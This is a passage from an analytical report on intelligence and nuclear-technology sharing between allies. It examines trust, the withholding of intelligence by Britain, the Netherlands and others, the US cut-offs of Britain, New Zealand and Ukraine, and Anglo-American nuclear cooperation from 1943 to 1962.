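Tuinier divided the grounds for trust into ability, integrity and benevolence, or goodwill. National officers thought little of the ability of the EU's intelligence bodies, often without knowing them well, and this held cooperation back. Shared professional standards helped moderately. Goodwill helped most, contrary to Tuinier's expectations. In daily work, trust between individuals mattered more than trust between organisations or countries. Officers who distrusted the EU as an institution could still work easily with people there whom they recognised as genuine intelligence officers. One respondent, quoted by Leiden University (2025), called closing up "very safe, but very ineffective in cooperation".

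Tuinier chose the EU because it was an unusual case, in which he expected social ties to be easier to see. His results therefore can't show how much those ties count in the Dutch relationship with Washington, where the stakes are much higher and the imbalance of power is much greater. His respondents also needed their employers' approval to take part, and most people probably like to describe themselves as good colleagues. Still, EU members have no formal obligation to share intelligence and no powerful state polices them, so hierarchy alone cannot explain why they cooperate. According to Tuinier, Walsh reached a similar conclusion in a separate article about the EU.

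Formal agreements may matter more over longer periods. Frigo interviewed security practitioners about intelligence sharing between the EU and Britain after Brexit and found that trust at lower levels made the relationship flexible, but its long-term stability still depended on government-level agreements.

If hierarchy keeps intelligence flowing, partners should keep sharing with an ally whose politics take an alarming turn for as long as they need what they get in return. If personal trust matters more, sharing could survive a hostile president but suffer badly when he dismisses the officials whom partners know.

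### The boats in the Caribbean

Britain has territories in the Caribbean and for years helped the United States find boats suspected of carrying drugs. It usually sent its intelligence to a multinational task force in Florida, and the US Coast Guard then stopped the boats, detained the crews and seized the drugs. In September 2025 the US military began destroying boats instead.

*UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns* (Bertrand, 2025), published by CNN on 11 November, reported that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence about these boats. According to Bertrand's sources, British officials believed the strikes, which had killed 76 people by then, were illegal, and Britain did not want to be complicit. The pause had begun more than a month earlier and was still in force.

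She named none of her sources. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the story false, and CNN stood by it, according to WBUR's *What the U.S. loses when our allies stop sharing intelligence*. The British government said it does not comment on intelligence matters, but Downing Street did not deny the report, as Daily Sabah's *UK halts sharing some intel with US over deadly Caribbean strikes* noted. A British spokesperson also called the United States "our closest ally on security and intelligence", according to the Washington Examiner's *UK stops sharing some intel with US over drug vessel strikes* (2025).

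The British statements are compatible with CNN's report, because a minister could truthfully say that Britain still shared intelligence with the United States if it had stopped sharing on only one subject. Dan Lomas, who studies British intelligence, told WBUR that the foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, had suggested something like this. Rubio's denial is harder to reconcile with the report, though he gave no details. A narrow British pause is the more likely explanation, but no named official or document has confirmed it.

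Canada reportedly attached a caveat to its intelligence. Bertrand's sources said Canada would continue its own long-running operation with the Coast Guard but had told Washington not to use Canadian intelligence to help target boats for deadly strikes. In public, a defence spokesperson said only that the Canadian operation was "separate and distinct" from the strikes. The report gives no date for the condition and no sign that it would expire.

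A caveat lets Canada keep sharing intelligence, but Canada has to trust the Americans to respect it. Britain may have doubted that they would. Its lawyers may also have thought a caveat would not be enough, since some international lawyers hold that governments must stop such support altogether. Just Security's *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support* makes that argument.

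After CNN's report, Colombia's president, Gustavo Petro, publicly posted an order for law-enforcement intelligence at every level to suspend communications and other dealings with US security agencies. In the translation that Himes and Castro quote, the order would last as long as the missile attacks on boats continued. Petro's stated reason was the human rights of people in the Caribbean. As written, the order went much further than the quiet British pause, but it may have changed less in practice, because within days his interior minister, Armando Benedetti, said that Colombia would keep working with the American agencies.

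### Dutch caution and a Danish warning

The evidence from the Netherlands is firmer because the heads of both intelligence services spoke on the record. In October 2025 they told the newspaper de Volkskrant that they were sharing less with the United States, according to DutchNews' *Dutch intelligence services now share less information with US* (2025). Erik Akerboom, head of the civilian service, said his service now decided case by case whether to share information. His military counterpart, Peter Reesink, said, "That we sometimes don't tell things anymore, that is true."

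Dutch intelligence officials were worried about human rights violations and the politicisation of intelligence, so they doubted both American intentions and competence. They said developments in the United States had never before directly shaped Dutch intelligence ties. Akerboom would not specify what his service was withholding. Himes and Castro, citing the Financial Times, say the cuts in sharing included intelligence on Russia.

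The chiefs gave no start or end date. *Security services still sharing data with US despite concerns* (DutchNews, 2025) reports that an April 2025 investigation by de Volkskrant and the television programme Nieuwsuur found that the services were not scaling down their cooperation with the Americans. The services therefore probably began to hold things back between April and October, though they may already have been doing so in April and the journalists' sources didn't know or didn't say.

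Neither chief could rule out that raw data about Dutch citizens was still reaching the United States. Dutch officers may therefore have become more selective about which individual reports they shared while bulk data kept flowing, as the difference between agents' reports and signals intelligence would suggest. Meanwhile, the Dutch were exchanging more intelligence, including raw data, with a group of northern European services. DutchNews attributes that increase to Russia's war in Ukraine, so it would be wrong to treat all of it as a replacement for sharing with Washington.

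Denmark had an unusually direct reason to doubt the United States, because Trump wanted to acquire Greenland, part of the Danish kingdom. In December 2025 the Danish Defence Intelligence Service wrote in its annual public assessment that the United States was using economic power, including threats of high tariffs, to impose its will. It added that Washington no longer ruled out military force, even against allies.

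The Danish assessment is a striking public judgement from a service with close American ties. Orden explains in *Rethinking European intelligence cooperation* that the Scandinavian countries' strategic position made them valuable to US intelligence during the Cold War, and that long partnerships followed. She thinks the new US administration is challenging the shared interests and mutual trust behind those partnerships. But the Danish service did not announce any cut in intelligence sharing in its assessment, and a service alarmed by an ally's government may still need that ally's satellites.

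### What the Snowden disclosures changed in Germany

It is too early to tell from the recent cases how long such caution lasts, but the later course of an older dispute between Germany and the United States is known. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the scale of American surveillance. That October, reports that the agency had targeted Chancellor Angela Merkel's mobile phone caused outrage in Germany. Merkel protested, and in July 2014 her government told the CIA's chief in Berlin to leave.

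Intelligence cooperation carried on. The main reported interruption came in 2015, during a further scandal over search terms that the NSA had supplied to Germany's foreign intelligence service, some of them aimed at European targets. In May, German media reported that the service had stopped giving the NSA internet data from its listening station at Bad Aibling in Bavaria. The German government had demanded a reason for each search term, and the NSA had not provided one. Other exchanges continued, and by January 2016, about eight months later, the media were reporting that the internet surveillance had resumed.

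Deeks (2016) lists several reasons why intelligence services constrain one another only to a limited extent: few are in a position to impose constraints, the constraints are not binding, and governments sacrifice principles for security. Germany illustrates the last reason. It had strong grounds for complaint, but it also needed American help against terrorism, and the Islamist attacks in Paris in January and November 2015 made that need hard to ignore.

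The German case is only a partial guide to the Dutch one. Germans were angry that the Americans had spied on them, whereas the Dutch chiefs were worried about what might happen to intelligence they had chosen to share. Withholding intelligence addresses that worry much more directly.

### Whether professionals keep politics out

Many practitioners think that intelligence cooperation continues out of public view while politicians quarrel. A former head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, told Gioe that cooperation on signals consists of "experts talking to experts about highly technical matters". Allied services also have a selfish reason to continue, since the United States often gives them more and better intelligence than it receives. One senior Western officer told Gioe that there was no alternative to finding a way to keep working with the Americans.

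A good deal of evidence suggests that doubts about an ally can limit intelligence sharing without ending it. German cooperation outlasted the Snowden affair, Colombia's order to suspend intelligence sharing faded quickly, and the reported British pause covered a single subject. The Atlantic Council wrote in March 2026 that the signs of allied caution were "not yet a sea change", although it saw them as evidence that trust was eroding.

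But the argument assumes that professionals want to keep sharing and politicians get in their way. In the Netherlands, the heads of the services themselves gave professional reasons for the new caution. In Britain, Lomas says, intelligence officials and government lawyers questioned the legality of the strikes. He connects this to the years after 2001, when British agencies became involved in American operations such as extraordinary rendition, the secret transfer of suspects between countries. British intelligence has since tried to show that it works within the law. Services that have learned to ask how an ally will use their intelligence may withhold more of it when they object to that use. Professional culture therefore seems to protect sharing from tariffs and insults better than from doubts about how an ally will use the intelligence.

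Intelligence sharing also needs professionals at both ends. In April 2025 Trump dismissed the director of the NSA and his deputy without explanation. Gioe writes that this ended the hope that senior military officers in charge of intelligence agencies would be somewhat safe from the purges. If Tuinier's findings about personal trust apply to relations with Washington, dismissals like these could do more damage than a trade dispute, because a foreign service has to rebuild trust with people it doesn't know.

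Reuters reported in November 2026 that intelligence sharing among US agencies and with Congress had also slowed during Trump's second term, and in some cases temporarily stopped. The story, which appeared as NDTV's *US Intelligence Sharing On Iran, Other Threats Slowed Under Trump*, drew on eight current and former officials and people briefed on the matter. The CIA had stopped co-authoring assessments with the National Intelligence Council, which combines the views of the 18 US intelligence agencies. The FBI had withheld some intelligence from the National Counterterrorism Center for several weeks because of a dispute over who should investigate a killing. Two former officials and one current official said some analysts avoided contradicting the White House for fear of retaliation.

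The agencies dispute part of this account. The CIA said it "participates fully" in producing the president's daily briefing and works through the council. An official at the office of the director of national intelligence said the number of assessments had stayed close to historic levels. According to the story, tensions between that office and the CIA have eased since Tulsi Gabbard resigned as director in June 2026, and her successor, Jay Clayton, has resumed briefings to Congress on election threats.

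The Reuters report is evidence about the competence of American agencies, but it does not measure what allies send to the United States or receive from it. A foreign service that warns one American agency about an attack, or about a company smuggling AI chips, has reason to wonder whether the warning will reach the other agencies that need it, and whether the assessment it gets in return is what the analysts think.

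Gioe warns, however, that if close allies sanitise their reports too heavily, American agencies may receive orders to do the same, and both sides could then share less and less. Most allies would run short of intelligence well before the United States did.

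## When the stronger ally cuts off intelligence

The United States can stop supplying intelligence to a partner during a political quarrel and wait for the partner to feel the loss, as it did with Britain in 1973, New Zealand from 1985 and Ukraine in March 2025. Most allies lack this option because they would run short of intelligence first.

### How a central position becomes leverage

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explain how a country can use its place in a network to coerce others. Networks of money and information tend to grow around a few hubs. Newcomers join the network that already has the most users, and the hub's operators learn from the extra traffic, which attracts more users. Businesses build these hubs for efficiency, but a government with legal authority over a hub can use it for its own purposes.

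It can do so in two ways. It can read the traffic that passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch every inmate. It can also shut others out of the hub or penalise them for using it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

A government can use a hub on its territory to collect data and to cut other countries off only if it has domestic institutions that can force the hub to obey. In 2019 the United States and its allies could make the financial messaging system that banks use hand over data and exclude particular countries. Washington could also demand data from American internet companies, but it had no institutions for cutting other countries off from the internet. The June 2026 directive supplied a way to cut foreigners off from AI models.

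Farrell and Newman were writing about economic networks, and mainly about pressure on adversaries. They distinguish network power from the simpler case in which one state depends on another and has no substitute supplier. The 1973 and 2025 suspensions look more like this simpler case, since Washington stopped sending its own material. The suspensions fit better under the broader definition in Drezner's *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (2020), which covers any use of a network position to gain a bargaining advantage.

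New Zealand is a clearer example of network power. The NSA reportedly asked the other Five Eyes members to remove American content from what they sent to Wellington, so the cut-off also affected British and Australian reports. The third-party rule already entitled Washington to ask for this. The United States had also threatened to use the other kind of network power by spying on New Zealand, according to an NZ Herald report on the private papers of David Lange, the prime minister at the time.

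The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected members of such networks to depend on each other, and expected that dependence to become more equal over time. Farrell and Newman think hubs usually become more dominant. Cut-offs are a useful test of this disagreement because they can give a partner a very strong reason to build a substitute.

### Three suspensions compared

Ukraine is a partner of the United States but not a treaty ally, so the 2025 pause did not break a promise to defend it. The pause is therefore weaker evidence of how the United States would treat a NATO member.

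| | Britain, 1973 | New Zealand, from 1985 | Ukraine, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Britain's decision to deal with Washington jointly with its European partners | A ban on nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered warships | A public row between the two presidents and American pressure for a ceasefire |
| Scope | Some especially sensitive intelligence, perhaps much more | Military intelligence and a disputed share of signals intelligence | Intelligence support, with unclear limits, and military aid |
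| Duration | Short, with no clear end date | Many years, with exceptions | About a week |
| What continued | Probably much of the agencies' routine exchange | Membership of the Five Eyes network and some raw intercepts | Ukraine's own collection |
| What the partner did | Returned to private talks with Washington | Kept the ban and spent more on its own agency | Accepted a proposal for a month-long ceasefire |
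| How supply returned | Without a public announcement | Gradually | By joint announcement on 11 March |

The British dispute began soon after Britain joined the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, in January 1973. In April Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, proposed a declaration of principles between the United States and the Community. He wanted it to link economic and security questions, and he expected to draft it privately with the British. Edward Heath, the British prime minister, was under pressure from France to act with the other members. He also suspected that the Americans would use their military protection of Europe to win economic concessions. That summer he decided that Britain would tell the other members about its discussions with the Americans but keep the Europeans' own discussions from them.

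The US State Department's *Transcript of Telephone Conversation Between President Nixon and the President’s Assistant* records Kissinger's response on 9 August. He told Nixon that he was cutting the British off from "intelligence special information". If the British were going to share everything with the Europeans, he said, the Americans could not trust them with a special relationship. This was partly the ordinary worry of any government that shares a secret, but Kissinger also wanted to "show our teeth", and he predicted that the Europeans would soon give way: "All they have to understand is that they can lose us." He had the agency heads carry out the order, supposedly as part of a review of all such relationships, so that it would not seem to come from the White House.

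Accounts differ on what the agencies then did. The historian Richard Aldrich, quoted in Western Independent, writes that the NSA "went quiet" and the CIA suspended "certain intelligence materials". Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which brings together the country's intelligence chiefs, discussed the problem at four meetings in a row. The head of GCHQ flew to Washington amid panic in London, according to *The Real Special Relationship*, Air Mail's review of a book by Michael Smith. But Middle East Eye's *British diplomats probed Kissinger on possible use of force against Saudis* reports that the CIA and NSA largely ignored Kissinger's order.

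Both versions could be partly true. An agency that holds back "certain" materials may still send others, and a complete break would have hurt the signals agencies on both sides. The meetings in London show that the British were alarmed, but not how much they had lost.

Accounts of New Zealand's case disagree about how much signals intelligence sharing continued. A Labour government came to power in 1984 and barred nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships from the country's ports. *Dealing with Wayward New Zealand*, published in the 1980s by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, describes a broad break in which the United States suspended most military cooperation and withdrew from agreements on sharing military intelligence. *US Signals Thaw In 20-Year Military Standoff With New Zealand*, an AFP story carried by DefenceTalk in 2005, likewise says that Washington had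 withheld military and intelligence cooperation since 1985, with exceptions.

*Nuclear-free New Zealand*, an entry in Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia, emphasises that the country's signals intelligence agency, the Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB), continued to operate as part of the Five Eyes.

Filer (2019), who had access to some of the GCSB's records, takes a position between these accounts in *Signals Intelligence in New Zealand during the Cold War*. He finds that the United States significantly reduced New Zealand's access to signals intelligence, but that the GCSB kept intercepting signals and sharing them with its allies. Its station at Tangimoana intercepted 165,174 messages in the year covered by the agency's 1985–86 annual report. After French agents bombed the Greenpeace ship Rainbow Warrior in Auckland in July 1985, the GCSB asked the NSA and GCHQ to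 monitor certain Paris telephone addresses. Filer doesn't say whether they agreed, but the request shows that the GCSB could still ask them for help.

According to a press report on the same annual report, quoted in the security researcher Bruce Schneier's *New Zealand Espionage History*, most of the raw traffic the GCSB used came from "GCHQ/NSA sources". That phrase does not separate British from American material. Still, the accounts are fairly consistent if the Americans held back many finished reports and much military intelligence while raw intercepts kept arriving for New Zealanders to translate and analyse. This would also have suited the Americans, who could punish New Zealand and still benefit from its analysts' work. This explanation is an inference, however. Filer also relies partly on a draft history by Colin Hanson, the GCSB's first director, who had good reason to stress how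 close his agency came to ruin.

The military side of the dispute lasted much longer than the British episode. In September 1986 the United States suspended its obligations to New Zealand under ANZUS, their 1951 security treaty with Australia, and called New Zealand "a friend, but not an ally", according to ADST, an American association that records diplomatic history. Wilson reported in *U.S. links continue* (1989), using declassified American papers, that the two armed forces still kept up some low-level cooperation.

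In late February 2025 President Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, argued on camera in the Oval Office. The United States then froze military aid and, on 5 March, restricted intelligence sharing, according to Kyiv Independent's *US resumes sharing intelligence with Ukraine, Gabbard confirms* (2025). On 11 March, at talks in Saudi Arabia, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a month-long ceasefire, and the two governments said that aid and intelligence sharing would resume, as Michigan Public (2025) reported. A US official soon told CNN that both had fully resumed, according to Euromaidan Press' *US resumes intelligence sharing and military aid to Ukraine* (2025).

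According to Just Security, American intelligence had warned Ukraine of Russian attacks for three years, which gave it time to activate air defences, move valuable equipment and tell civilians to take shelter. In Al Jazeera's *How will US pause on intelligence sharing affect Ukraine?*, the political scientist Mikhail Alexseev thought that a halt in arms deliveries would not do much damage for at least two months, but that the loss of intelligence would have immediate effects. Withholding intelligence is an especially quick way to put pressure on a country at war, because an army can't stockpile warnings of future attacks as it can shells.

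The Kyiv Independent (2025) reported that Ukraine's military position weakened during the pause. Russia was already on the offensive, so it is hard to say how much of the damage the pause caused. A brief from Carleton University in Canada adds that Russian forces could operate with less fear of precision strikes.

### Whether the threats worked

Within a week, the United States got what it had asked of Ukraine. But Ukraine had also lost American military aid, so the result can't show what the intelligence pause would have achieved by itself. Russia did not agree to the month-long ceasefire, and no pressure on Ukraine could make Russia stop fighting.

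The cut-off succeeded in changing how Britain consulted Washington. By September 1973 Heath's government had resumed private talks with the Americans, dropped its plan to show the records to the rest of the Community, and was briefing the Americans on what the Europeans were saying. But the Community's draft declaration that month kept economic, political and security questions apart, which Kissinger had hoped to prevent. He had also put pressure on Britain by holding up talks on improving its Polaris nuclear missiles and stopping special briefings on monetary negotiations. Robb concludes in *A strained partnership?* that American coercion was effective against Heath, but less so when Washington later pressed Harold Wilson's governments to soften their defence cuts.

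New Zealand kept its ban. Washington was asking it to reverse a public policy at the centre of the dispute, whereas Heath could give way on who saw which documents without most voters noticing. Washington may also have wanted to discourage other allies from copying New Zealand. That is a reasonable motive for a punishment even after it has failed to change New Zealand's mind, but whether it deterred anyone is nearly impossible to measure, because nobody can count the bans other governments decided against.

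Selection bias affects these cases too, because when a government gives in at the first hint of a cut-off, there is no suspension for historians to study.

### Planned substitutes and new ones

New Zealand built more of its own intelligence capacity after 1985, but some of the expansion had begun before the dispute. The Tangimoana interception station opened in 1982, so it can't have been a response to the suspension, although Te Ara mentions it and a second new station, at Waihopai, straight after describing the ban on nuclear ships. Tangimoana replaced an old station with poor working conditions.

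The suspension contributed more to the Waihopai station. The GCSB first considered intercepting satellite communications in 1979, but the government approved a station only in 1987, partly because of the crisis with Washington. It opened in September 1989 with a single dish, and the government hoped it would make the country less dependent on intelligence from others. The suspension probably led the government to fund an idea that already existed. New Zealand also responded to the crisis by increasing the GCSB's budget, which let it hire more staff.

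None of this replaced American help. The agency acknowledged that it could not sustain the burden if it lost all American help with collection, according to research by Alexandra Neems that Filer cites. A GCSB paper from the early 1980s had already concluded that New Zealand would never meet all its intelligence needs alone and should contribute to the common effort. A better-equipped GCSB could rely a little less on its partners while giving them more. New Zealand hedged but stayed in the network, which fits Farrell and Newman's view that hubs are hard to displace better than it fits the expectation that the imbalance would fade.

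Britain first responded with diplomacy in 1973. It had much less time than New Zealand to decide on a substitute for the lost intelligence, and less need of one once private talks resumed.

The evidence for Europe is harder to interpret. The pause in Ukraine shocked NATO allies, according to the Atlantic Council, and it led people to ask whether other countries could fill the gap if the Americans stopped again. The Belfer Center (2025) at Harvard put that question to the historian Calder Walton within days. European services have since moved closer together in some respects. The Dutch, for example, are exchanging more with northern European services, though the pause probably just strengthened a trend that Russia's war had already started. In March 2026 a former head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, called for a fresh approach to cooperation with American intelligence. By then,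 Europeans were also worried about the boat strikes and the threats to Greenland, and it is hard to say which of these worries was behind any particular decision.

New Zealand's experience suggests that replacing lost intelligence takes time even when a government clearly wants to. Waihopai opened more than four years after the cut-off began. A one-week pause is too short to build a replacement such as a new satellite, so it must affect other allies mainly by changing what they expect next time. The Carleton brief draws this lesson for Ukraine, noting that the United States had shown it was willing to withdraw critical intelligence and might do so again.

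### What a suspension costs the supplier

Suspending intelligence sharing does the supplier the least harm when the intelligence flows mostly in one direction. Ukraine depended on American warnings during the pause and could not threaten Washington with a comparable loss. A suspension is also less risky for the supplier if it is easy to reverse. The president can order intelligence sharing to resume, whereas the United States wrote its 1946 nuclear cut-off into law. Resuming does not make up for the warnings the receiver missed, because a warning that arrives a week late is useless.

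The supplier loses more from a cutoff if it relies on what its partner collects. New Zealand had little to offer overall, but it is in a region where the other members have few listening posts. During the Falklands War of 1982, it monitored Argentine naval traffic and helped Britain locate enemy ships. Hanson writes that "powerful voices in Washington" wanted to end all intelligence ties after New Zealand banned nuclear ships, and that the NSA's director, Lincoln Faurer, was among the senior officials who argued against damaging the five-nation arrangement. Faurer had to consider the whole network, because removing one country would also have made work for the other four.

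Hosting bases also gives an ally leverage. American communications and intelligence sites in Australia, including Pine Gap, supported the US nuclear deterrent, and Australia received special access to American intelligence in return, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Responding to New Zealand's Challenge to Western Security in the South Pacific*. If Washington cut Australia off, it would be breaking a bargain that gives it sites it can't easily move elsewhere.

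In October 1973, two months after Kissinger's order, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. The United States wanted to fly spy planes over the war from Britain's bases in Cyprus, and Heath refused. The University of Warwick's *Transcript of Nixon phone call reveals depth of collapse* (2011) presents the refusal as retaliation and says that the quarrel over spy flights lasted until the summer of 1974. But Heath also wanted to stay neutral to protect Britain's oil supply, and he suspected that the Americans would pass the pictures to Israel, so revenge may not have been his main motive. Once the fighting ended in late October, Britain let American planes use Cyprus to monitor the ceasefire, but only after consulting the presidents of Egypt and Cyprus.

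Whatever Heath's reasons, the refusal shows that an ally's leverage can depend on timing. Kissinger had little immediate need of Cyprus when he gave his order in August, but by October he needed it to monitor a war. A government that cuts off an ally cannot know which of that ally's airfields it will soon need.

Officials in the supplier's government can also limit a suspension, as Faurer tried to do. Trump's dismissal of the NSA's director in 2025 may have weakened that protection. In June 2026 Intelligence Online reported that American lawmakers were also seeking to protect intelligence cooperation with the Five Eyes and partners such as Japan, because many allies were questioning Washington's reliability.

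## Nuclear research between allies, 1943 to 1962

In 1946 an American law stopped the United States from sharing nuclear weapons research with Britain, its wartime partner in building the atomic bomb. Only Congress could change the law, and full cooperation on weapons did not resume until 1958. By then Britain had developed atomic and hydrogen bombs of its own.

### Promises made in wartime

In 1941 and 1942, Britain and the United States were each least interested in sharing nuclear research when they believed they were ahead. British scientists made the first convincing case that an atomic bomb was practical in 1941. American officials proposed a joint project that autumn, but the British thought they were ahead and hesitated. By the end of 1942 the Americans had overtaken them and were restricting the information they gave Britain.

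Winston Churchill pressed President Franklin Roosevelt to restore the exchange, and they signed an agreement at Quebec on 19 August 1943. The two countries promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or tell a third country about the project without each other's consent (Atomic Archive, *Quebec Agreement*, 1943).

The agreement provided for "full and effective" exchange between scientists working on the same part of the project. It restricted exchange about the design, construction and operation of large plants by requiring a joint committee to approve each arrangement. The Americans built most of these plants because building them twice in wartime would have been wasteful. Britain therefore helped to develop the bomb without learning everything about how to manufacture it.

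Roosevelt and Churchill initialled a memorandum at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, in September 1944. It said that full collaboration for military and commercial purposes should continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". When Roosevelt died the following April, American officials had no authenticated copy. Churchill's covering letter, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, shows that the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, had to ask the British for one.

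Both documents were secret, and the Senate had approved neither as a treaty. Britain published the Quebec text only in 1954, according to the UK Parliament's treaty record *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943).

### How the promises failed

In November 1945 President Harry Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada, Clement Attlee and William Lyon Mackenzie King, signed a new memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. They soon disagreed about what the phrase meant. Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, an internal State Department history, describes the dispute.

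Attlee argued that Britain had voluntarily given up its work at home during the war and was now entitled to American help with its new programme. He complained that the Americans were much less willing to cooperate where Britain would gain than on raw materials, which benefited them. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him it might oblige the United States to help build a plutonium plant. The Quebec text gives Truman's reading some support, since it treated plants separately, but the Hyde Park memorandum fits Attlee's better.

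American officials also objected to plutonium reactors in a country that would be so exposed in a future war. They thought they might have to register a new agreement with the United Nations, which was then discussing international control of atomic energy, and feared the publicity would damage those talks.

The Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, became law on 1 August 1946. It barred the US government from giving weapons information to any other country, including Britain. Few members of Congress knew about the wartime promises to Britain, because the secrecy that protected the bomb project had also hidden them. McMahon reportedly told Churchill years later that the law would have been different if he had known. Opinion had also hardened after British police arrested Alan Nunn May in March 1946. May, a physicist, had passed secrets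 to the Soviet Union while working on the project in Canada.

Britain still had some leverage through its uranium ore, much of it from the Belgian Congo. Under an interim deal of July 1946, Britain and the United States split new supplies equally. Britain stockpiled far more than it could use while the American programme ran short, so the United States reopened negotiations in late 1947. The resulting arrangement of January 1948 gave the United States most of the available ore. In return, Britain got an exchange of information in nine areas, as far as national laws allowed. The arrangement also replaced the Quebec Agreement, so Britain lost its right to be consulted before the United States used the bomb.

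Britain got a poor bargain, because it could deliver ore immediately but had to accept whatever information American law permitted. Arneson acknowledges that the United States continued to share less than the British wanted, and blames the 1946 Act.

### Britain builds its own bomb

On 8 January 1947 Attlee and five other ministers secretly decided that Britain would make an atomic bomb. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, argued that the country could not accept an American monopoly. The McMahon Act strengthened his case, but Britain had announced its plutonium reactors before the act passed, and many ministers and officials thought a great power should have the bomb anyway. As with New Zealand's listening stations, the cut-off encouraged a project the government was already considering.

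William Penney, who led the weapons work, had spent part of the war at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. He and his colleagues brought home a good deal of knowledge, which they kept despite any legal limits on sharing.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and American and British officials began discussing how to combine their programmes. In January 1950, Klaus Fuchs confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. Fuchs, a German-born physicist, had gone to Los Alamos with the British mission and later ran theoretical physics at Harwell, Britain's main nuclear research centre. The Americans had relied on a British assurance that he was not a security risk, and the talks collapsed. In May 1951 the British diplomat Donald Maclean, another Soviet agent, fled to Moscow. He had been a secretary of the joint committee that dealt with nuclear cooperation, so his defection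 probably damaged American trust further.

Fuchs gave Washington a good reason to doubt Britain's competence, though not its goodwill. His exposure made the law harder to change, but it can't explain why Congress had passed it more than three years earlier. Excluding the British would not have kept the secret, because two Americans at Los Alamos, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, were also Soviet agents.

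Britain exploded its first atomic bomb off north-western Australia on 3 October 1952. It began testing hydrogen bomb designs in the Pacific in May 1957. The early results were disappointing, and the first full success came on 8 November.

### Why cooperation resumed

Congress had loosened the law slightly in 1954, allowing the government to tell allies about the size, weight and effects of American weapons but not their design. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which suggested that Soviet missiles could soon reach American cities. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan visited Washington later that month, and President Dwight Eisenhower agreed to ask Congress to change the law. Congress amended it the following summer, and the two countries signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958. The agreement allowed them to exchange weapon designs,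 and some AI proposals now use it as a model.

Britain's skill was probably only part of the reason cooperation resumed, though a popular explanation is that Britain had proved its ability and at last had something worth trading. The 1958 law supports this explanation because it allowed the closest cooperation only with an ally that had made "substantial progress" on its own weapons. The congressional committee in charge explained that testing a few bombs would not be enough, and Britain was the only ally that qualified. But if British skill alone had been decisive, cooperation should have resumed much sooner after the 1952 test. Britain's first fully successful hydrogen bomb test may have helped to persuade Congress, but it can't have persuaded Eisenhower, because it came about two weeks after he had made his promise.

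Sputnik explains the timing much better. In the threshold model, it raised the value of cooperation, so Washington could accept a partner it trusted no more than before. But the thaw had started by 1954, and Sputnik does not explain why Congress wrote a law that only Britain could satisfy. Eisenhower was also willing to share nuclear technology with France, according to *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*, William Burr's documentary history for the Wilson Center.

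Others credit the recovery of trust. Eisenhower and Macmillan had worked together in North Africa during the war, and after the spy scandals Britain had introduced much stricter vetting of officials with access to secrets. Yet in November 1956, less than a year before Sputnik, Eisenhower had forced Britain and France to abandon their invasion of Egypt over the Suez Canal, so trust would have had to recover very quickly to explain the change. The law also limited what Eisenhower could do, however much he personally trusted the British.

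France offers a rough test of these explanations. It exploded its first bomb in February 1960, when Americans were still worried about Soviet missiles, but the United States refused to help the French weapons programme. President Lyndon Johnson made that refusal formal policy in 1964. American officials were quarrelling with Paris over how to organise NATO, and some feared that a French bomb would set off an arms race in Western Europe. President John F. Kennedy warned Macmillan that helping France would make Germany more likely to want nuclear weapons, according to *The French Bomb, with Secret U.S. Help* (Burr, 2011).

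The contrast between Britain and France suggests that neither a successful test nor the Soviet threat was enough by itself. But France's programme was less advanced than Britain's, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of trust. Most likely, Sputnik triggered the change, Britain's progress made the country eligible, and trust had to be high enough for Congress to take the risk. It is hard to rank the causes more precisely from one success and one refusal.

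### Skybolt and Nassau

The 1958 agreement gave Britain better warheads, but Britain still had no lasting way to deliver them. In 1960 Britain cancelled its own long-range missile, Blue Streak, and arranged to buy Skybolt, a missile the Americans were developing for launch from bombers. Skybolt was expensive, and its first five test flights failed. In late 1962 the Kennedy administration decided to cancel it.

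Washington saw this mainly as a decision about a bad weapon, but London saw it as a threat to the whole British nuclear force, and some people suspected that the Americans wanted Britain to lose that force. Macmillan met Kennedy at Nassau, in the Bahamas, that December and obtained Polaris missiles instead. Britain would build the submarines and warheads, and would assign the force to NATO except when its "supreme national interests" were at stake.

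A supplier can therefore harm an ally without intending to punish it. Britain had some leverage at Nassau because it had a working weapons programme and had given American Polaris submarines a base in Scotland. But four years after regaining cooperation, it depended on a missile programme it did not control.

### France and the art of saying no

France had started moving towards a bomb before 1956, but the Suez crisis strengthened the argument that it could not rely on the United States. When Kennedy offered France Polaris missiles on terms similar to Britain's, President Charles de Gaulle turned him down, and in 1966 he took France out of NATO's military structure.

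American policy changed under President Richard Nixon, who thought that a stronger French force would help the West against the Soviet Union. The French armaments ministry asked for help with its missiles in December 1969, and Nixon decided to provide it after meeting President Georges Pompidou in February 1970. *National Security Decision Memorandum 103, 'Military Cooperation with France'* (1971, Wilson Center Digital Archive) limited the help to areas that would not "provide France with a distinct new capability". The United States would make existing French missiles more reliable but would not help design new ones.

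French engineers sent summaries of their technical problems, the Americans replied with advice, and the two sides then met to discuss it. The Pentagon refused to help with a system for navigating by the stars, because greater accuracy would let France aim at Soviet weapons as well as cities. The French said the help they did get saved them time and money.

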